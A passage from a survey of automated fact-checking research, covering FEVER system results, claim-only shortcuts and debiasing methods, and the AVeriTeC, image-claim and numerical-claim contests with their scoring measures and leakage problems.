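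Two systems from 2021 gained more by using larger transformers that processed all the selected sentences together. LisT5 used T5, a text-generating model with 3 billion parameters, and scored 75.87%. Stammbach's system used the context of the whole page to select evidence and predicted verdicts with a 900-million-parameter version of DeBERTa. It scored 76.80%.

ProoFVer generates a proof along with the verdict. As *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the proof is a sequence of triples, each containing a piece of the claim, a piece of the evidence and a symbol for the logical relation between them. Fixed rules turn the sequence of symbols into a verdict. For the FEVER claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", a proof could pair "Canadian" with "American" in the evidence and mark them as incompatible, which would make the claim refuted.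 (Under the guideline about Shakira's citizenship, this claim arguably lacks enough information, but the annotators labelled it refuted.)

ProoFVer was trained on 145,449 FEVER claims with proofs that a program generated using rules of thumb. Its FEVER score of 76.82% was the highest of any published system at the time, so producing a readable proof did not require giving up accuracy. A later system, QA-NatVer, needed only 64 training examples, with proofs written by hand.

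DeHaven and Scott's *BEVERS* (2023) then beat it with a carefully tuned conventional pipeline. The pipeline searched page titles and page text separately, allowed for small spelling differences in names, and followed links from the sentences it found first. It multiplied the score of each sentence reached through a link by the score of the sentence that led to it, so that weak leads would not displace good evidence. Following links raised the share of development-set claims with complete evidence from 92.0% to 94.4%. DeHaven and Scott attribute most of their success to tuning, but did not thoroughly test which choices caused it.

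*M3* (Bai, Colas and colleagues, 2024) replaced page search with dense retrieval of individual sentences. It adds each sentence it finds to the query and searches again. One example is the claim that the actress Sheryl Lee "has yet to appear in a film as of 2016". According to her page, she appeared in *Café Society* that year. *Café Society* has its own page and is described there as a film. The system can easily find this second page once it has the title from the first.

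| System | Main design | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (2018) | Word overlap and an attention network | 48.84% | 27.45% |
| UNC-NLP (2018) | Title matching and neural sentence selection | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| GEAR (2019) | Graph of sentences | 71.60% | 67.10% |
| Soleimani and colleagues (2020) | BERT, one sentence at a time | 71.86% | 69.66% |
| KGAT (2020) | Graph of sentences and words | 74.07% | 70.38% |
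| DREAM (2020) | Graph of verbs and their arguments | 76.85% | 70.60% |
| LisT5 (2021) | Large generative model | 79.35% | 75.87% |
| Stammbach (2021) | Whole-page context and a large transformer | 79.20% | 76.80% |
| ProoFVer (2022) | Generated proofs | 79.47% | 76.82% |
| BEVERS (2023) | Tuned conventional pipeline | 80.24% | 77.70% |
| M3 (2024) | Repeated dense sentence retrieval | 80.54% | 77.43% |

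All these scores are on the hidden test set. BEVERS has the best confirmed FEVER score and M3 the best label accuracy, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MRR-FV*, reported better results with a system that retrieves evidence in several steps and reasons over groups of linked sentences.

Two higher published figures are not comparable. Bazaga, Liò and Micklem (2023), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Fact Verification by Language Model Distillation*, report a FEVER score of 86.15%, but their system retrieves facts from Wikidata, such as "Al Jardine, has nationality, American". The FEVER score requires Wikipedia sentences, and the paper does not explain how the facts were matched to them. The 86.74% in Bekoulis and colleagues' review comes from KILT, a collection of tasks that reuses FEVER's claims under different conditions.

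### Where the points came from

BEVERS loses 2.5 points to missing evidence, compared with the baseline's 21.4, and 19.8 points to wrong labels, compared with the baseline's 51.2.

Better retrieval accounts for much of the early improvement. On the development set, the share of claims with complete evidence retrieved rose from 44% for the baseline to about 87% for UNC-NLP's published system and 94% for KGAT. Classification accuracy given the annotators' evidence rose less, from 80.8% for Thorne and colleagues' original network to about 89% for RoBERTa. However, better retrieval also gives the classifier cleaner evidence, so the two contributions cannot be separated exactly.

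After 2020, most of the gain came from the verdict step. KGAT and BEVERS found complete evidence for almost the same share of development claims (94.37% and 94.41%), yet BEVERS scored 7.3 points higher on the test set. Again, little of the gain came from combining sentences. In DeHaven and Scott's experiments with RoBERTa, a version that compared the claim with one sentence at a time scored 76.09%, and also processing all the sentences together raised the score only to 76.89%.

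Claims that need evidence from several pages remain harder, mainly because systems don't find all of it. M3 found complete evidence for 94.0% of development claims overall but only 71.9% of multi-page claims. *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (2020) reports that replacing KGAT's retrieval step with one that searches repeatedly improved its results on such claims, even without retraining the other steps. Multi-page claims make up only about 15% of the development claims that need evidence, so a system can score high on FEVER and still do poorly on them.

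### Guessing from the claim

Models with higher verdict accuracy may be using evidence better, but they could also be recognising the style of FEVER's false claims. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) tested this with a claim-only baseline, a BERT model trained on FEVER's claims and labels without evidence. It labelled 61.7% of development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This was better than any of the original baselines, which used evidence, and about eight percentage points below UNC-NLP's system.

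To find what gave the labels away, they ranked pairs of neighbouring words by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Here p(w, l) is how often phrase w occurs in claims with label l, p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have that label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. A phrase ranks high if it is common and strongly linked to one label. About 20% of FEVER's training claims are refuted, but refuted claims contain 90% of the occurrences of "yet to", 88% of "failed to", 87% of "refused to" and 83% of "did not". The development set has the same patterns, so a model that learns them scores higher there too.

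Annotators introduced these phrases when they negated true claims. The software highlighted "not", which may have changed their wording without removing the pattern. The claim about Sheryl Lee needs two pages of evidence, but it contains "yet to", one of the strongest clues, so a classifier could guess the correct label without reading either page.

Some claim-only accuracy could instead come from facts BERT learned from Wikipedia, which was part of its original training data. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of network twice, once starting from word representations learned on a large body of text and once from random numbers. The first version scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%. The second could learn only from FEVER's claims and labels, so wording must explain most of the claim-only accuracy.

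The FEVER score only partly protects against this shortcut, because a system can return evidence that it did not use. For example, a system could take its labels from the claim-only BERT and its evidence from Athene, which found complete evidence for 85.2% of the claims that needed it. If label accuracy were the same for all three labels and unrelated to retrieval, this system would score about 56% (0.617 × (1 + 2 × 0.852) / 3), enough for fifth place in the 2018 contest.

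The shortcut does not explain all the later progress. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone, no better than BERT, but 88.9% with evidence, which suggests that the stronger model's advantage came from using evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, when the model had to choose only between "supported" and "refuted", adding evidence raised its accuracy by only 13 points, from 79.1% to 92.2%.

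### The symmetric test

To remove the shortcut, Schuster and colleagues built a test in which every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. They started with 239 pairs of a claim and its evidence from FEVER. For each, they wrote a second pair that had the same label but stated contrary facts, then swapped the evidence between the pairs. One of their examples, in slightly different words, works like this:

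| Claim | Evidence | Correct label | Guess from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Refuted | Supported |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Supported | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Supported | Supported |

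The first row is from FEVER, and the last column shows what a model would answer if it had learned only that "did not" signals a false claim. That model gets two of the four right. Any other model that ignores the evidence also gets two right, because it must give the same answer both times a claim appears, and that answer is correct only once.

UNC-NLP's classifier scored 81.8% on supported and refuted claims from the development set, but only 58.7% on the new test. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older inference network, from 80.8% to 55.9%. The new scores look barely better than guessing, and the models used the evidence far less reliably than one would expect from their development-set scores. They must still have used it to some extent, because the published accuracies appear to cover only the newly created pairs, and a model that ignored the evidence would get just one of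 the three new pairs in the table right.

The drop also has causes other than wording. Many of the new sentences contradict reality. Johnson, for example, never played for a team called the Giants, and a model that learned about his career during pretraining may have trouble ignoring that knowledge. In some pairs, the evidence also doesn't fully justify the label. A sentence linking Stanley Williams to a Los Angeles gang is labelled as supporting the claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, although it mentions neither Cuba nor his age. But two people who labelled a sample of 285 pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so such pairs cannot explain accuracies below 60%.

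### Training against the shortcut

Schuster and colleagues also tried to fix the training by giving more weight to examples in which a telltale phrase appeared with an unexpected label, such as a supported claim containing "did not". After re-weighting, refuted claims accounted for 35% of the weighted occurrences of "did not", down from 83%.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a claim-only model, but only during training. One method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities and trains the main model on the result. When the claim-only model already gives the right answer with confidence, the main model learns little from that example, so it learns mostly from claims whose wording is uninformative or misleading. This method gained 9.8 points on the symmetric test. A second method, which gives less weight to examples that are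 easy for the claim-only model, gained 7.5.

Both methods require researchers to know that the shortcut is in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this requirement by using a very small transformer in place of the claim-only model, on the assumption that a weak model will rely on whatever shortcuts are available.

| Method, applied to BERT | FEVER development set | Symmetric test |
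|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting (Schuster and colleagues) | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Product of experts with a claim-only model | 86.0% → 84.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Product of experts with a small transformer | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |

All three methods improved results on the symmetric test and slightly lowered them on FEVER, as one would expect if they made the models rely less on wording. But even with these methods, the best model got a third of the symmetric pairs wrong.

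### Changing the claims and the evidence

Other researchers changed the data. In FEVER 2.0, the 2019 contest, builders made fact-checking systems, breakers wrote claims to fool them, and fixers used those claims to improve the systems. The winning breakers generated claims with a language model and a targeted vocabulary. According to Bekoulis and colleagues, Hidey and colleagues then used adversarial claims to improve a system that had scored 49.94% in the 2018 contest. The new version scored 68.80% on the original test, although other changes may have contributed.

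FEVER 2.0 claims are still harder than ordinary FEVER claims. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model that could run its own searches in small collections of annotated passages. It classified 80% of 100 FEVER claims correctly, but only 67% to 69% of the FEVER 2.0 claims in two runs. With so few claims, the size of this gap is uncertain.

VitaminC, which Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay published in 2021, keeps the claim the same and changes the evidence. Schuster and colleagues' 2019 paper had already given an example of why this is useful. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until she won one in July 2019. A system should support the claim if it retrieves the earlier version of her Wikipedia page and refute it if it retrieves the updated version. The phrase "failed to" appears in both cases, so it cannot help the system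 choose between them.

VitaminC collects such cases from Wikipedia's revision history and adds artificial ones, pairing claims with passages that are nearly identical but lead to different verdicts. The symmetric test does the same with only 239 examples, whereas VitaminC is large and Wikipedia's editors wrote much of its evidence. The paper reported that training on VitaminC raised accuracy on adversarial fact-checking tests by about 10%. Because the dataset supplies the evidence, it cannot test whether a system would find the updated page.

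HoVer was created because many FEVER claims need only one page of evidence. It has about 26,000 claims, and according to *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (2022), 46% of them require two steps of retrieval, 36% three and 18% four. Its creators found that an existing system's performance fell sharply as the number of steps rose.

On CFEVER, a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER, BEVERS correctly labelled 74.0% of the claims that needed evidence from one page and 63.1% of those that needed two. Its FEVER score, which also requires complete evidence, fell much further, from 70.5% to 21.9%. So for most of the two-page claims it labelled correctly, it had not found the complete evidence. It may have inferred the label from part of the evidence or from the wording of the claim.

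FEVEROUS makes retrieval harder by using evidence from anywhere in a Wikipedia article, including tables, while FEVER and HoVer use only the introductions. About 41% of its claims can be checked with sentences alone, and the rest need table cells, with or without sentences. While building the dataset, the researchers tracked whether models could predict labels without evidence, to limit such shortcuts. Their baseline found both correct evidence and the correct verdict for only 18% of claims.

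Later scores on FEVEROUS are higher, but it is again hard to separate the effect of retrieval from that of verdict classification. Chen and Li ran each of four trained classifiers, unchanged, on evidence from two retrieval systems for the same 7,890 claims, then scored each set of verdicts with each set of evidence. They traced most of one gain to the submitted evidence. Published FEVER results rarely include such a comparison, so readers can only estimate how much each step contributed.

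### Large language models on a public benchmark

Large language models can in principle attempt FEVER without being trained on it. *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (2023) describes running GPT-3.5 on all the development and test claims. The prompts contained the claim, and the model answered from what it had learned in training. The label "not enough information" is awkward here because it refers to what is in Wikipedia, not to what the model has learned. The paper therefore also reports a run on the development claims without that label.

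A model could achieve high accuracy in such an experiment for at least three reasons. Its training might have covered the relevant facts, its predictions might rely on the wording of false claims, or its training data might have included the FEVER claims with their labels. FEVER's training and development labels have been public since 2018, so they could easily be in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web. The test labels are hidden, so direct memorisation is less likely for the test set, but the Wikipedia pages that contain the evidence are also common training material.

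Evidence helps a model only if the model uses it. Pavlíček and colleagues' model reached 80% accuracy on FEVER, close to the label accuracy of BEVERS, but it searched only a small collection selected from the annotations. Its accuracy fell by 14 points when it searched all of FEVER's Wikipedia text. The model also has only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would do. On CFEVER, whose claims were new, GPT-4 labelled at most 48.4% correctly in late 2023, compared with 69.7% for BEVERS, which had been trained on the dataset.

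A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes too. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) does this with a classifier that can use only a language model's internal representation of the evidence. After the researchers swapped the evidence, the classifier gave the label that matched the new evidence about 46% of the time and kept the original label about 23% of the time. Before the swap, the classifier was right only about 44% of the time, while the language model's own answers were right about 81% of the time. Representations of the claim gave higher accuracy than those of the evidence, which may be due to the shortcut that Schuster and colleagues found in 2019.

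Swapped evidence also guards against memorised labels, since a model that has memorised "refuted" for the first Magic Johnson claim will get the third row of the table wrong. But the symmetric test has been public since 2019, so models may have been trained on it, and a new test would need newly written pairs.

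## Checking real claims against the web: AVeriTeC and numerical claims

LIAR has real claims without evidence, and FEVER has evidence for claims that annotators invented. MultiFC combines real claims from fact-checking sites with search results as evidence, but nobody checked whether the results for a claim were enough to judge it.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, showed that search results often lack the evidence needed to refute a false claim, or contain it only because they include the fact-check itself. For example, before a fact-checker looked into the rumour about Rachel Levine and the cover of Vanity Fair, nobody had much reason to publish a page saying she was not on it. A search would find little useful evidence until the fact-check appeared, and would then find its verdict. A system tested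 on those later results may look accurate because it has copied the fact-checker's answer, which is a form of leakage.

### How AVeriTeC builds its evidence

AVeriTeC was designed to avoid both problems. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset and the first contest based on it. The original dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The evidence for each claim is a short list of questions, with answers from web pages that predate the claim. There are four verdicts: supported, refuted, "not enough evidence", and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", which covers claims that are true only on a selective reading of the facts.

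One claim, dated 2 November 2020 and attributed to the US congressman Morgan Griffith, is that the United States "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The annotators' evidence was as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
| When did emissions drop? | In 2017 they were 6,472.3 million metric tons |
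| Did they rise after 2017? | Yes. After three years of decline, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018 |

Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017 and then rose, so the annotators chose "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". That verdict is open to dispute, because the third answer covers only carbon dioxide and stops almost two years before the claim, and a 3.4% rise would still leave emissions well below their 2007 level. The evidence is laid out in steps, so a reader can see which step they disagree with.

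At least three annotators work on each claim. The first takes the main claim from a fact-checking article and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. The second writes questions, answers them using the article and the web, and chooses a verdict. The third chooses a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two verdicts match, the claim enters the dataset. Otherwise, two more annotators repeat the last two steps, and the organisers discard the claim if those verdicts differ too. Between 20% and 28% of the claims in the original dataset and the 2024 test set needed this second round.

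The third annotator's check catches evidence that would convince only someone who had read the article. It probably also makes the dataset easier than real fact-checking, because it removes the claims on which careful readers disagree.

### Knowing what to ask

The annotators who wrote the questions had read the fact-check, so they knew what to look for. A system starts with only the claim and some details about it. To see how much this matters, researchers searched the web for evidence on 20 claims using different queries. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report the results:

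| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a language model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build the knowledge store | 19 of 20 |

The difference between 6 and 9 could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The annotators' questions did much better, which suggests that the hardest part of retrieval is working out what to ask. Searching for the wording of the emissions claim, for example, may well find pages about falling emissions, but someone has to think of asking whether emissions later rose.

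The last row of the table refers to a fixed collection of web pages that the organisers gave to every team, because using Google search for thousands of claims is expensive. To build this knowledge store, they ran queries based on each claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. They also ran misleading queries, with names, dates or events changed, to add plausible but irrelevant pages, and they included the pages the annotators had used. In 2024 the store held an average of 955 documents per claim.

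Searching the store is therefore easier than searching the web, because the annotators' questions helped to choose its contents. The winning system in 2025 used the claim itself as its query, the method that found complete evidence for only 6 of 20 claims on the open web. However, the program that extracted the store's text from web pages often failed. One team, Papelo, found that it had mishandled at least one of the annotators' pages for 297 of the 500 development claims. Papelo used Google instead and came fifth in 2024, so open search was still competitive.

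### Scoring evidence by its wording

Two good fact-checkers may ask different questions and cite different pages, so a scorer cannot simply look for the annotators' sentences, as FEVER's does. The 2024 contest compared wording with METEOR, the measure of word overlap that CheckThat! used for claim normalization. The scorer pairs each of the system's question-and-answer pairs with at most one of the annotators', choosing the arrangement with the highest total:

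evidence score = highest total METEOR score / number of annotators' pairs

The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which the evidence score is at least 0.25 and the verdict is correct. The scorer ignores everything after a system's tenth pair.

Suppose a system returns two pairs, A and B, for the emissions claim, and their METEOR scores against the annotators' three pairs are:

| | 2007 total | 2017 total | Rise after 2017 |
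|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The best arrangement matches A with the 2017 total and B with the 2007 total, which gives (0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.30. The evidence passes, although it omits the later rise that made the claim misleading. If the system had returned only A, its score would have been 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, and even a correct verdict would have received no credit. Returning more pairs therefore helps. When the organisers added two copies of every question to their baseline's output, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

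A more serious problem is that evidence can score highly for similar wording even when its facts contradict the annotators' evidence. For the claim that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018, a system repeated these two figures as its evidence and scored highly, although the annotators had found £21,588 and £23,720. For a claim about the distance that British drivers should leave when overtaking cyclists, a system answered both of its own questions with "No answer could be found" and also received a high score. Good evidence can also score poorly. To check a claim that foreign correspondents in China work in an open and free environment, a system cited a survey in which nearly half reported interference, harassment and physical violence. The human rater gave this evidence full marks, but the automatic score was low because the annotators had cited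 censorship instructions instead.

The organisers asked the competing teams to rate samples of one another's evidence. Across 278 ratings, the automatic score had almost no correlation with the human ratings for coverage of the annotators' evidence (0.005) or relevance to the claim (0.008). The human ratings were imperfect too, since someone gave the contradictory teacher salaries the top mark for coverage. Schlichtkrull and colleagues thought that the ratings ranked the teams in much the same order as the contest, but their figures only partly support this. The last-placed team's evidence averaged 3.3 out of 5 for coverage, while the second-placed team's averaged 2.8. Neither average is precise, because there were only about 13 ratings per team.

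### Fact-checks in the knowledge store

The 2024 winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. The winning system used GPT-4o to write questions, answer them from retrieved pages and choose the verdict. Eighteen of the 21 entries beat the baseline.

During the contest, the organisers discovered that an error in date formats had let later web pages into the knowledge store. For some claims, these included the published fact-check, exactly the kind of leak that AVeriTeC was meant to prevent. The error affected only the 1,215 newest test claims, so the other 1,000 can serve as a comparison:

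| AVeriTeC score | Unaffected 1,000 claims | Affected 1,215 claims |
|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI | 61% | 64% |
| HUMANE | 55% | 58% |
| CTU AIC | 45% | 55% |
| Dunamu-ml | 50% | 50% |
| Papelo (Google search) | 49% | 46% |

The full results suggest that the leak helped teams that used the knowledge store. Of the 15 teams that described their systems, the 12 that used the store scored on average about five points higher on the affected claims than on the others, while the three that used Google scored slightly lower. Three systems are too few to be sure, and the two sets of claims differ in other ways. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concluded that the leak did not greatly favour any group of teams, partly because one system that used Google also did better on the newer claims. The winner's lead does not depend on the leak, but CTU AIC's third place might, since it ranks fifth on the unaffected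 claims. The organisers later released a corrected store.

### From 63% to 33%

In 2025 the winning score was 33.17%, about half the earlier one. The organisers had changed almost everything about the contest, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,215, dated up to August 2023 | 1,000, from 2024 |
| Models allowed | Any | Only models that teams could run on the organisers' machine |
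| Hardware and time | No limit | One graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, and an average of one minute per claim |
| Evidence from | Knowledge store or web search | Knowledge store only |
| Evidence measure | METEOR of at least 0.25 | Ev2R recall above 0.5 |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% |

The hardware rules were introduced because newsrooms have little money for expensive models, and because nobody can reproduce a result after a company withdraws or changes the model behind it.

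The new evidence measure, Ev2R, uses a language model to split the annotators' evidence into single facts and check whether the system's evidence supports each one:

recall = annotators' facts supported by the system's evidence / all the annotators' facts

The evidence for the emissions claim might split into four facts: the 2007 total, the 2017 total, the three years of decline and the 3.4% rise. A system that finds only the two totals has a recall of 2/4, or 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so its verdict gets no credit. If it also finds the rise, its recall is 0.75 and a correct verdict counts. Evidence with different totals would get no credit, however similar its wording. Ev2R can also calculate precision, the share of the system's facts that the annotators' evidence supports, but the contest score left it out to avoid penalising useful background.

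The correlation with human ratings rose to about 0.41 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, based on 198 ratings. These values are clearly better than zero, but the score is still a rough guide to whether the evidence for any one claim is good. A system can still fail when its evidence proves the verdict with different facts, because recall counts only the annotators' facts.

The limits on models probably explain less of the fall than one might expect. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the winning system's 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4o, the score dropped to 26.9%. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 31.8%. This test is rough because nobody had adapted the system to these models. Still, CTU AIC, the team behind the winning system, had scored 50% with a GPT-4o system in 2024. The stricter evidence measure is the most likely main cause of the fall, though the newer claims may also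 have been harder. Scoring the same outputs with both measures would separate these effects.

### Rare verdicts and a constant answer

The 2025 systems almost never earned credit on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The test set had about 42 claims with the first label and 17 with the second, and the winner earned a point on roughly four of the first group and one of the second. Four of the seven teams earned no points on either.

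The human ratings suggest that the verdicts were often wrong, although some of these failures could be correct verdicts with inadequate evidence. When a rater considered a system's evidence conflicting, the system had labelled the claim refuted 65% of the time and conflicting only 6% of the time. When the rater considered the evidence insufficient, the system had used that label only 24% of the time.

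Teams also had little reason to work on these labels. In 2024 Papelo found that its language model predicted them too often, and stopped it from predicting them at all. On the 2025 test set, the same decision would have lowered the score by at most 5.9 points, because only 5.9% of the claims had either label. But these labels matter to fact-checkers, who could otherwise publish a false "refuted" verdict on an unsettled claim.

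Refuted claims made up 71.9% of the 2025 test set, as one would expect of claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. The winning system scored 40% on refuted claims and 18% on supported ones, so its evidence must have passed the threshold for at least 40% of the refuted claims. If it had answered "refuted" every time with the same evidence, it would have scored at least 28.8% (0.40 × 71.9), more than the second-place team's 27.07%. Giving the four labels equal weight would reduce the winner's score from 33% to about 18.5%.

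### Claims with pictures

AVeriTeC left out claims that depend on images, although many rumours online consist of a real photograph with a false caption. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, describe a contest to verify such claims. The dataset has 1,297 claims, 352 of them for testing. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search, which looks for other pages showing the same picture, on 67% of the test claims, so the organisers added pages found this way to the knowledge store. They left out fact-checking sites.

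The scorer again uses Ev2R, and the threshold for recall is 0.3. If the annotators' evidence includes an image, the system's image must also score at least 8 out of 10 for similarity. Teams could use any model.

HUMANE won with a score of 0.5455, compared with 0.1136 for the baseline. The runner-up scored 0.5369, a difference of three claims. Both used versions of Google's Gemini. HUMANE also used a better tool to extract text from the stored pages, which gave it 24% more material about the text of the test claims. As with AVeriTeC, rare verdicts were a problem. HUMANE got none of the roughly 21 "not enough evidence" claims right, and two of the seven or so with conflicting evidence.

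One concern was that the models might have learned about the claims in training. HUMANE scored 0.73 on the 22 test claims published after January 2025, when its model's training data ended, and 0.53 on the older ones. There is therefore no sign that it depended on remembered claims, although 22 claims are too few to rule this out. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

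Automatic and human ratings of coverage correlated at about 0.3, and pairs of human raters at about 0.5, so even a perfect scorer could hardly have matched individual raters much more closely than they matched one another. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation between automatic and human ratings was only about 0.05. HUMANE submitted only text, which raters often found sufficient, but the scorer required images wherever the annotators had included them. The winning score therefore partly reflects how the scorer treats missing images, and may well understate the quality of the evidence.

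### Claims with numbers

Systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest did especially badly on numerical claims, averaging 16% compared with 30% on claims about events or properties. In 2024 the average was 29% for both. Akhtar and colleagues think the new measure contributed to the gap, which makes sense because under METEOR, the earlier measure, a wrong figure counts as only one mismatched word. They also describe numerical claims as more straightforward to verify, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

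QuanTemp is a benchmark made entirely of numerical claims. Sinha and Shrestha (2026) report in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that it has over 15,000 claims from 45 fact-checking organisations and more than 423,000 pieces of evidence. Each claim is labelled true, false or conflicting. The 2025 CheckThat! contest used QuanTemp's training data, with new test claims in English and additional data in Spanish and Arabic.

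V, Setty and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, chose claims using a program that analyses each claim's grammar and keeps those with more than one phrase containing a number. Requiring more than one avoids keeping a claim only because it mentions "Covid-19". A manual check of 1,000 English claims found the method 95% accurate.

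The resulting claims fall into four types. Almost half of the English ones are statistical, such as the claim that unemployment in Ohio is 7.2% but over 10% if one includes people who have stopped looking for work. Checking this requires two figures based on different definitions. About a quarter are "temporal", such as the claim that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. That claim contains a year, but checking it requires almost no reasoning about numbers. The rest concern intervals or comparisons.

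To find evidence, the organisers split claims into yes-or-no questions and sent both the claims and the questions to search engines, leaving out fact-checking sites. Their example is a claim that discretionary spending had risen by "20-some percent" in two years, or by over 80% with the stimulus. The first question is whether spending increased, and the second is whether the increase excludes the stimulus. Neither question covers the size of the increase, which the claim could easily have wrong.

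Teams received the top 100 results of a BM25 search for each claim and could also search the whole collection. The contest ranked them by macro-F1:

| | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 3,656 | 1,806 | 482 |
| Labels | True, false, conflicting | True, false, conflicting | True, false |
| Share of false claims | 62% | 85% | 57% |
| Macro-F1 of always answering "false" | 25.6 | 30.7 | 36.4 |
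| Second-placed team | 55.70 | 35.95 | 63.52 |
| Winner (LIS) | 59.54 | 50.34 | 96.15 |

LIS won in all three languages. It used one language model to write questions, a dense retriever to find evidence and a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter model to choose the verdict. In English it was the only team to beat the baseline from the original QuanTemp paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest English score, 25.57, is what a program would get by always answering "false".

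V and colleagues point out that the Arabic task had no "conflicting" label, the hardest to recognise, which may help explain LIS's high score. But the second-placed team had the same advantage and scored 33 points lower. LIS's retrieval and fine-tuning may account for part of this gap, as the organisers suggest. Some of the Arabic claims also came from AraFacts, an existing collection of fact-checked claims, so the models may have seen them in training. The published results don't show whether this happened, and they are weak evidence that checking numbers in Arabic is nearly solved.

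Larger models did not always do better. The TIFIN team, which came second in English, reported that smaller language models did better than ones with 70 billion parameters. ClaimIQ fine-tuned large models that did well on the validation data but finished second to last on the English test. The organisers concluded that models still have trouble interpreting numbers in context.

### Ranking a model's reasoning

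According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, the organisers of the 2026 contest had GPT-4o-mini reason about each claim many times, with settings that made its answers vary, and gave teams 20 of these "reasoning traces" per claim for training. Each trace ends in a verdict. Teams had to train a program to rank the traces and use the best ones to choose a final verdict. The idea is that a model that often reasons badly may still reason well in some attempts, so ranking them well could improve the results without a better model.

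The final score is the average of macro-F1 for the verdicts and recall at 5 for the ranking. A trace counts as relevant if its verdict matches the fact-checkers', so recall cannot reach 1 when more than five traces are correct. If 10 of 20 traces are correct, a perfect top five contains half of them, for a recall of 0.5. If all 20 are correct, every ranking has a recall of 0.25. Scores therefore look low even for good rankings, and easy claims lower the highest possible average.

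A correct verdict also does not guarantee sound reasoning. An example in CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026) concerns a photograph supposedly taken from a hacked account. Its 15 reasoning traces all reach much the same finding, that the evidence doesn't mention the photograph. The natural verdict would be "not enough evidence", but the task has no such label. Nine traces end in "false" and six in "conflicting", the label given for the claim. The six count as good reasoning and the nine as bad, although none of the 15 identifies any conflicting evidence.

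Sinha and Shrestha's system scored a macro-F1 of 58.98 and a recall of 24.77% on the English test, for a final score of 41.88. In Arabic, it scored 84.85 and 33.41%. The English macro-F1 is close to LIS's winning score from 2025, but the test claims were new and the task was different. "Conflicting" was again the hardest English label, with an F1 of 12.74, compared with 88.77 for "false". The English results also contain an error, because the F1 scores for the three labels average 57.98, a point below the published macro-F1.

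Their simpler second method used word counts and checked whether the numbers and dates in a trace matched those in the claim and the evidence. It added up support across traces with the same verdict instead of using only the best trace. Its macro-F1 was 58.78, and it did better on conflicting claims (18.02). Splitting claims into smaller ones, which the researchers had expected to help, lowered the first method's macro-F1 to 55.79.

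The first method did about as well on verdicts as one that compared numbers in the claim, the evidence and the trace. This is surprising because, as Sinha and Shrestha describe it, the classifier that ranks the traces receives only the claim's text and each trace's verdict, not the evidence or the reasoning. It can therefore learn only which verdicts tend to go with which kinds of claim, much like a claim-only baseline. Some information from the evidence still reaches it indirectly, because it can choose only verdicts that GPT-4o-mini produced in at least one trace.

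## Handing the whole task to a large language model

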